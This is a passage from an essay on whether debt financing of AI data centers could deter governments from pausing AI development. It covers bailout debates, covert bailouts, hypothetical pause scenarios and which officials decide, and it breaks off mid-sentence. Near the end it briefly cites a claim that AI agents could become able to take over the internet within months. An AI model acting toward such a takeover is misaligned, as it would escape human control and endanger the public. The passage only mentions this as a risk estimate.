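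Worry about AI debt can also lead officials to favor restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones, after heavy borrowing helped push up the government's interest costs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* He was trying to ease pressure on the bond market, but his suggestion could make a later pause more dangerous. If a company spreads its repayments evenly, about 5 percent of its debt falls due each year with 20-year bonds, but 20 percent with five-year bonds. With the shorter bonds, it would need to refinance four times as much debt during a one-year pause.

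Others treat the debt as a reason to stop building. AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* cites the danger to savings and pensions in its case against the data center boom. On this view, the government should act before the debt grows further, which is the opposite of what the fifth premise predicts.

### The argument over a bailout

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company wanted a government "backstop", then said she had worded the remark badly. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. Administration officials ruled out a backstop within two days, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

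David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States had at least five major AI developers, so others would replace any that failed. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) similarly argues that failure is normal in the technology industry and that nothing in it is "too big to fail". Both arguments are about one company failing, not a pause that affects all the leading developers.

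In June 2026 Trump spoke favorably of public stakes in AI companies, while Sacks, who had left his post, warned against nationalization (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Such stakes would give the government a direct financial reason not to pause. If it owned 10 percent of a $1 trillion lab, and a pause cut the lab's value by 69 percent, as Bayesian Investor forecasts, taxpayers would lose $69 billion.

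By August some investors expected the government to step in if AI companies could no longer borrow easily. One fund manager told Dow Jones that the AI buildout was "too big to fail" and compared it to the interstate highways. Matt Brill of Invesco disagreed. He thought it was too early to discuss a backstop because credit markets were working well and the main borrowers were strong.

Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, expects the government to end up bearing the lenders' risk, because it has begun to treat computing as strategic infrastructure and will not let data centers shut down. He extends an argument by Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, who said AI laboratories face such large liabilities that they will have to ask the government to nationalize them. If Feeley is right, the government would also be reluctant to shut data centers down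 for safety reasons.

The government can help AI companies without giving them public money. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt and covert bailouts. An overt bailout gives a company cash or guarantees, while a covert one helps it less visibly, through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They count a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November as a covert bailout, along with the securities regulator's August decision to exempt some data center debt from certain rules.

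The permitting bill is a bailout only in a loose sense, since its supporters might want faster construction even if no company were in trouble. But the distinction between open and covert bailouts helps explain the fifth premise. If a government wanted to protect lenders and so decided not to pause AI, that would be a covert bailout. It would cost taxpayers nothing at the time, and the public might never learn the reason for the decision.

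Politicians who openly rescued AI lenders would face critics on the left and right. From the left, *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urges Democrats to refuse a bailout, and *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (Sherer) calls on lawmakers to prepare now to resist demands for one. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, by the conservative columnist Horowitz (2026), accuses Republicans of leading the country back toward "too big to fail".

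A firm promise of no bailouts might discourage reckless lending, but it could also make a pause harder to order. A government that has ruled out rescuing lenders from the resulting defaults might conclude that it must leave AI alone to avoid a crisis. Critics who want both a pause and no bailout could avoid this problem by proposing help only for losses that a government order causes, not for losses from bad investments. The two would be hard to tell apart if AI companies were already struggling when the order came.

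### Four hard cases

**A pause right after an AI disaster** would be the least likely to fail because of debt. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its nuclear reactors for several years, although they were expensive and their owners had large debts. Trout suggests that an AI disaster might likewise bring a regulatory backlash, which would make a bailout less likely. Japan kept the reactors closed, but it also took control of Tokyo Electric, which owned the Fukushima plant, to keep the company from collapsing.

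The comparison is imperfect because Japanese utilities could burn more gas and raise their prices, while an AI lab that can't run its models has little else to sell. The financial damage could be severe, since an emergency order would come without preparation and investors would already be frightened. But if the disaster convinced officials that a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, the benefit in the earlier example would be $2.5 trillion, about three times the financial cost. Officials who feared a credit crisis would then be more likely to change the exemptions than to reject the pause.

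**A pause after a bust** could cost lenders less because they would already have taken some of the losses. Suppose a bank made a $100 million loan to a neocloud and sold it for $40 million during the bust. A later pause could cost the new owner at most $40 million on that loan, and the bank nothing.

By the end of the bust, a lender that still held data center loans might have used up much of its capital, so a further small loss could ruin it. Governments would also be desperate for economic growth. A pause would be much easier two or three years later, once lenders had rebuilt their capital and investors had bought data centers at low prices with less debt. Ramzanali warns that Congress tends to shelve broad reforms in the rush after a crash, and wants lawmakers to prepare their plans beforehand. Those plans could include rules for a pause.

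**A pause aimed at one laboratory** is the only one of the four that has happened. The government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares, and in September Trump boasted that he had stopped it from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. So the administration was willing to impose financial risk on one large borrower.

This could change as individual laboratories become more important to lenders. Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion of losses in the value of a planned Ohio campus if OpenAI defaults on its leases there, according to Feeley. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin, and the first phase should open in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. After that, an order that bankrupted OpenAI could also hurt Nvidia. But rival laboratories could rent the computers, which would limit the loss.

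**A pause announced years ahead** gives lenders time to reduce what they are owed before it begins, but they will do so only if they believe the announcement. Suppose the government announces at the start of 2027 that a pause will begin in January 2030. Lenders have just made $50 billion of five-year chip loans, which borrowers repay at $10 billion a year. If lenders believe the date and make no new loans that run past it, borrowers will owe $20 billion when the pause begins.

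If lenders doubt that the government will keep to the date, they might lend another $50 billion on the same terms at the start of 2028 and again in 2029. Borrowers would then owe $90 billion in January 2030, and the government would have more reason to back down. Either belief could therefore come true because lenders acted on it.

A government could make the date more believable by writing it into law, agreeing on it with other countries, or requiring new loans to include terms for the pause. But a later Congress could repeal the law. The announcement could also cause early defaults, as China's borrowing limits did.

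### Who decides, and how long debt could delay them

Central banks worry most about financial stability, but they do not decide AI policy. In the United States, a pause order could come from Congress, the Commerce Department or a state governor, and the Federal Reserve could only advise. The Treasury has more influence. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, chairs the council that monitors financial risks, and he attended the White House lunch with AI executives in September.

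State governors have the least reason to consider a national credit crisis. If New York blocks a data center, its residents avoid the noise and the higher electricity bills, while most of the lenders' losses fall elsewhere. No single state is likely to cause a crisis, so each can ignore the risk. Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble* warns that many local bans could together affect the whole country, especially now that so much of the spending is financed by debt. States might therefore cause a large construction pause that the federal government would have considered too dangerous.

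Debt might also delay a pause rather than prevent it. Officials could spend six months preparing emergency loans and helping borrowers refinance before imposing one. That delay would matter little if the danger were ten years away, but it would use up at least half the available time if Amodei is right that AI agents could become able to take over the internet in six to twelve months.

Lenders' caution might make a pause both less urgent and less expensive. In October 2026, nearly 40 percent of the fund managers...
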